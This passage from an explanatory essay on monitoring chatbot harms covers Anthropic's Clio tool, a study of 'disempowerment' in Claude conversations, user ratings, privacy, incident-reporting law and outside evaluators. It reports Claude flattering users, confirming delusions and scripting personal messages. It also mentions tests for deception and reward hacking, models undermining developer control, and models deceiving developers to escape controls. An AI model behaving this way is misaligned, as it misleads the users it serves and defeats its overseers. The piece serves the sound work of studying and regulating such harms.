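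Clio can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. It found a large group of requests for search keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, because staff knew they couldn't predict every risk.

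The program also helped staff check their safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their monsters could do. The classifiers had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. But this check relied on another language model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was, so it could miss anything that both the classifiers and that model overlooked.

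Clio is poorly suited to detecting rare harms. A harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. If Clio discarded any group with fewer than 50 conversations, it would discard those ten even if it grouped them all together. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and doesn't show what users do after a conversation.

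### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for a slow, personal kind of harm in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

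A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

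| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The problem was also concentrated in certain subjects. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, according to the paper's text, though Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. An average over all conversations would therefore greatly understate the risk to someone asking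 about a partner.

In some severe cases, Claude told people who believed they were being followed that ordinary events proved a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages in full and told users when to send them. Flattery was the most common cause of reality distortion, and Claude seldom invented facts outright. Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to it.

The researchers also looked for evidence that the potential harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. About 1 in 5,600 conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and mention it.

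Sharma and colleagues say that their rates are not precise estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but errors of one level can change the rates a great deal. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated just 10% of the moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the reported severe cases. Errors in the other direction are also likely, because the first screening missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

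The definition is also debatable, because someone who struggles to write in a second language may be glad to send Claude's words unchanged. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have received better advice from a friend or an internet forum. It is good evidence that worrying conversations occur regularly, but much weaker evidence of how much harm Claude caused.

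### Why high ratings can be a bad sign

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so differences in topic don't explain it.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. People who seemed to have acted against their values, or adopted judgements that weren't their own, gave lower ratings than average. But those who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

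Falling ratings can therefore warn a developer about broken code or advice that users regret, but they are a poor way to detect delusions. Suppose 80% of ordinary rated conversations get a thumbs-up, compared with 85% of those that distort the user's view of reality. If an update doubles the share of distorting conversations from 1% to 2%, the overall approval rate rises from 80.05% to 80.10%, which is far too small a change to notice and looks like an improvement.

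Treating high ratings as a warning would not work either, because most highly rated conversations are good. Ratings are more useful when compared with another measure. If approval rises while a classifier detects more reality distortion, staff have a reason to investigate. Surveying users weeks later could reveal regrets they didn't have at the time.

The result also partly supports the concern about using ratings as a reward signal. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but training with such a model may not remove the problem.

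Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before that rise, but the increase continued over several months, and the kinds of people who used Claude or rated its answers may have changed. Monitoring detected the trend but not its cause. A randomised comparison of the old and new models could have shown whether the new models contributed to it.

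### The cost of privacy, and of giving it up

Anthropic had to use rated conversations for this history because it keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. When users rate a conversation, they share its full text with the company. Users who give ratings may differ from other users, and they are more likely to give one when an answer is especially good or bad.

Privacy controls also slowed the investigation of the 2025 server faults. Anthropic said these controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The limits protected users but kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The company promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

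The same problem affects checks on automated graders. In an earlier study of how people use Claude, Anthropic had people check the model's classifications only on conversations users had chosen to share. This respected users' privacy, but a grader that does well on shared conversations may do worse on those people prefer to keep private.

Clio reduces the conflict but does not remove it. When Anthropic uses it to enforce its rules, staff turn off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees may see these results. Outsiders have also examined the ordinary version's defences. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information might be extracted from its summaries.

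Greater access to users' conversations would help find some harms, but people might then stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or abuse, or turn to a service with weaker safeguards. Asking affected users for permission is probably enough to investigate a coding fault, but it may not be enough when a user is losing touch with reality, because that person is unlikely to report a problem.

### What companies must report

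The EU AI Act requires developers to report some incidents. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but the EU has postponed its main rules for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

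The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A psychiatric emergency after months of conversations could qualify if the developer learned of it and saw a link to the chatbot. A million people becoming slightly lonelier probably would not, because the harm to each person might not be serious. Discrimination in hiring could count as a breach of rights, but a company that sees only its own decisions may not know that every other employer rejected the same applicants.

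The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include harm to public health or to society as a whole. Slow and diffuse harms fit more easily under this requirement. But a risk assessment is the company's own judgement of what might happen, not a report of an incident that has happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

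- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so that part of the law doesn't cover harm spread over millions of separate conversations. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state is due to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

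Public incident databases can't fill this gap, because they have the bias towards distinct events that Hoffmann noted.

### Who is checking from outside?

Outside assessors could examine how a company uses its monitoring data. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

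This is an improvement on earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it redacted nothing.

Redaction can still leave readers with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

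OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access in the pilot appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, made the same criticism but welcomed the choice of assessors.

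Much of this work concerns dangers other than gradual harm to users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closer to the subject of user harm. It describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such a review could reveal that a test is missing, as the one for sycophancy was in 2025. It would not show whether users are becoming more isolated, because that would require outcome data from users.

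More outsiders may soon have access to monitoring results. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and auditors may check only whether a company follows its procedures, not whether those procedures measure the right harms.

### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulation offers a model for stricter rules. Drug companies in the United States must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of learning about them, even if they doubt that the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the regulator, which combines reports on competing products and can order further studies of a drug already on sale.

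A similar system for chatbots would let hospitals report suspected cases without waiting for a developer to find them, and a regulator could notice that several companies' products were causing the same problem. Reporting suspicions would produce many false alarms, but these would matter less if a report led to an investigation instead of an automatic penalty.

Chatbots are also harder to monitor than drugs in other ways. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for years, but a chatbot may change several times before researchers have enough reports to recognise a pattern. Prescriptions record who took a drug and at what dose, but a doctor treating a delusional patient may not know which chatbot the patient used, let alone which version. Many of the possible harms, such as becoming less willing to apologise, are not medical, so people wouldn't see a doctor about them.

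Drug companies must run trials before a regulator allows them to sell a new medicine, which gives later monitoring a starting point. Chatbot developers need no such approval in the United States or the EU. Their advantage is that they can observe their product in use, compare versions by randomly assigning users to them, and withdraw a bad version within a day. Regulators could reasonably ask them for the failure rates of each new version and the one before it, without collecting anyone's conversations.

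Even a well-designed reporting system would miss some harms that come from many companies using similar models. A patient usually knows when they have taken a drug, but a job applicant rejected by ten employers may not know that all ten used the same model, and so has nothing to report.
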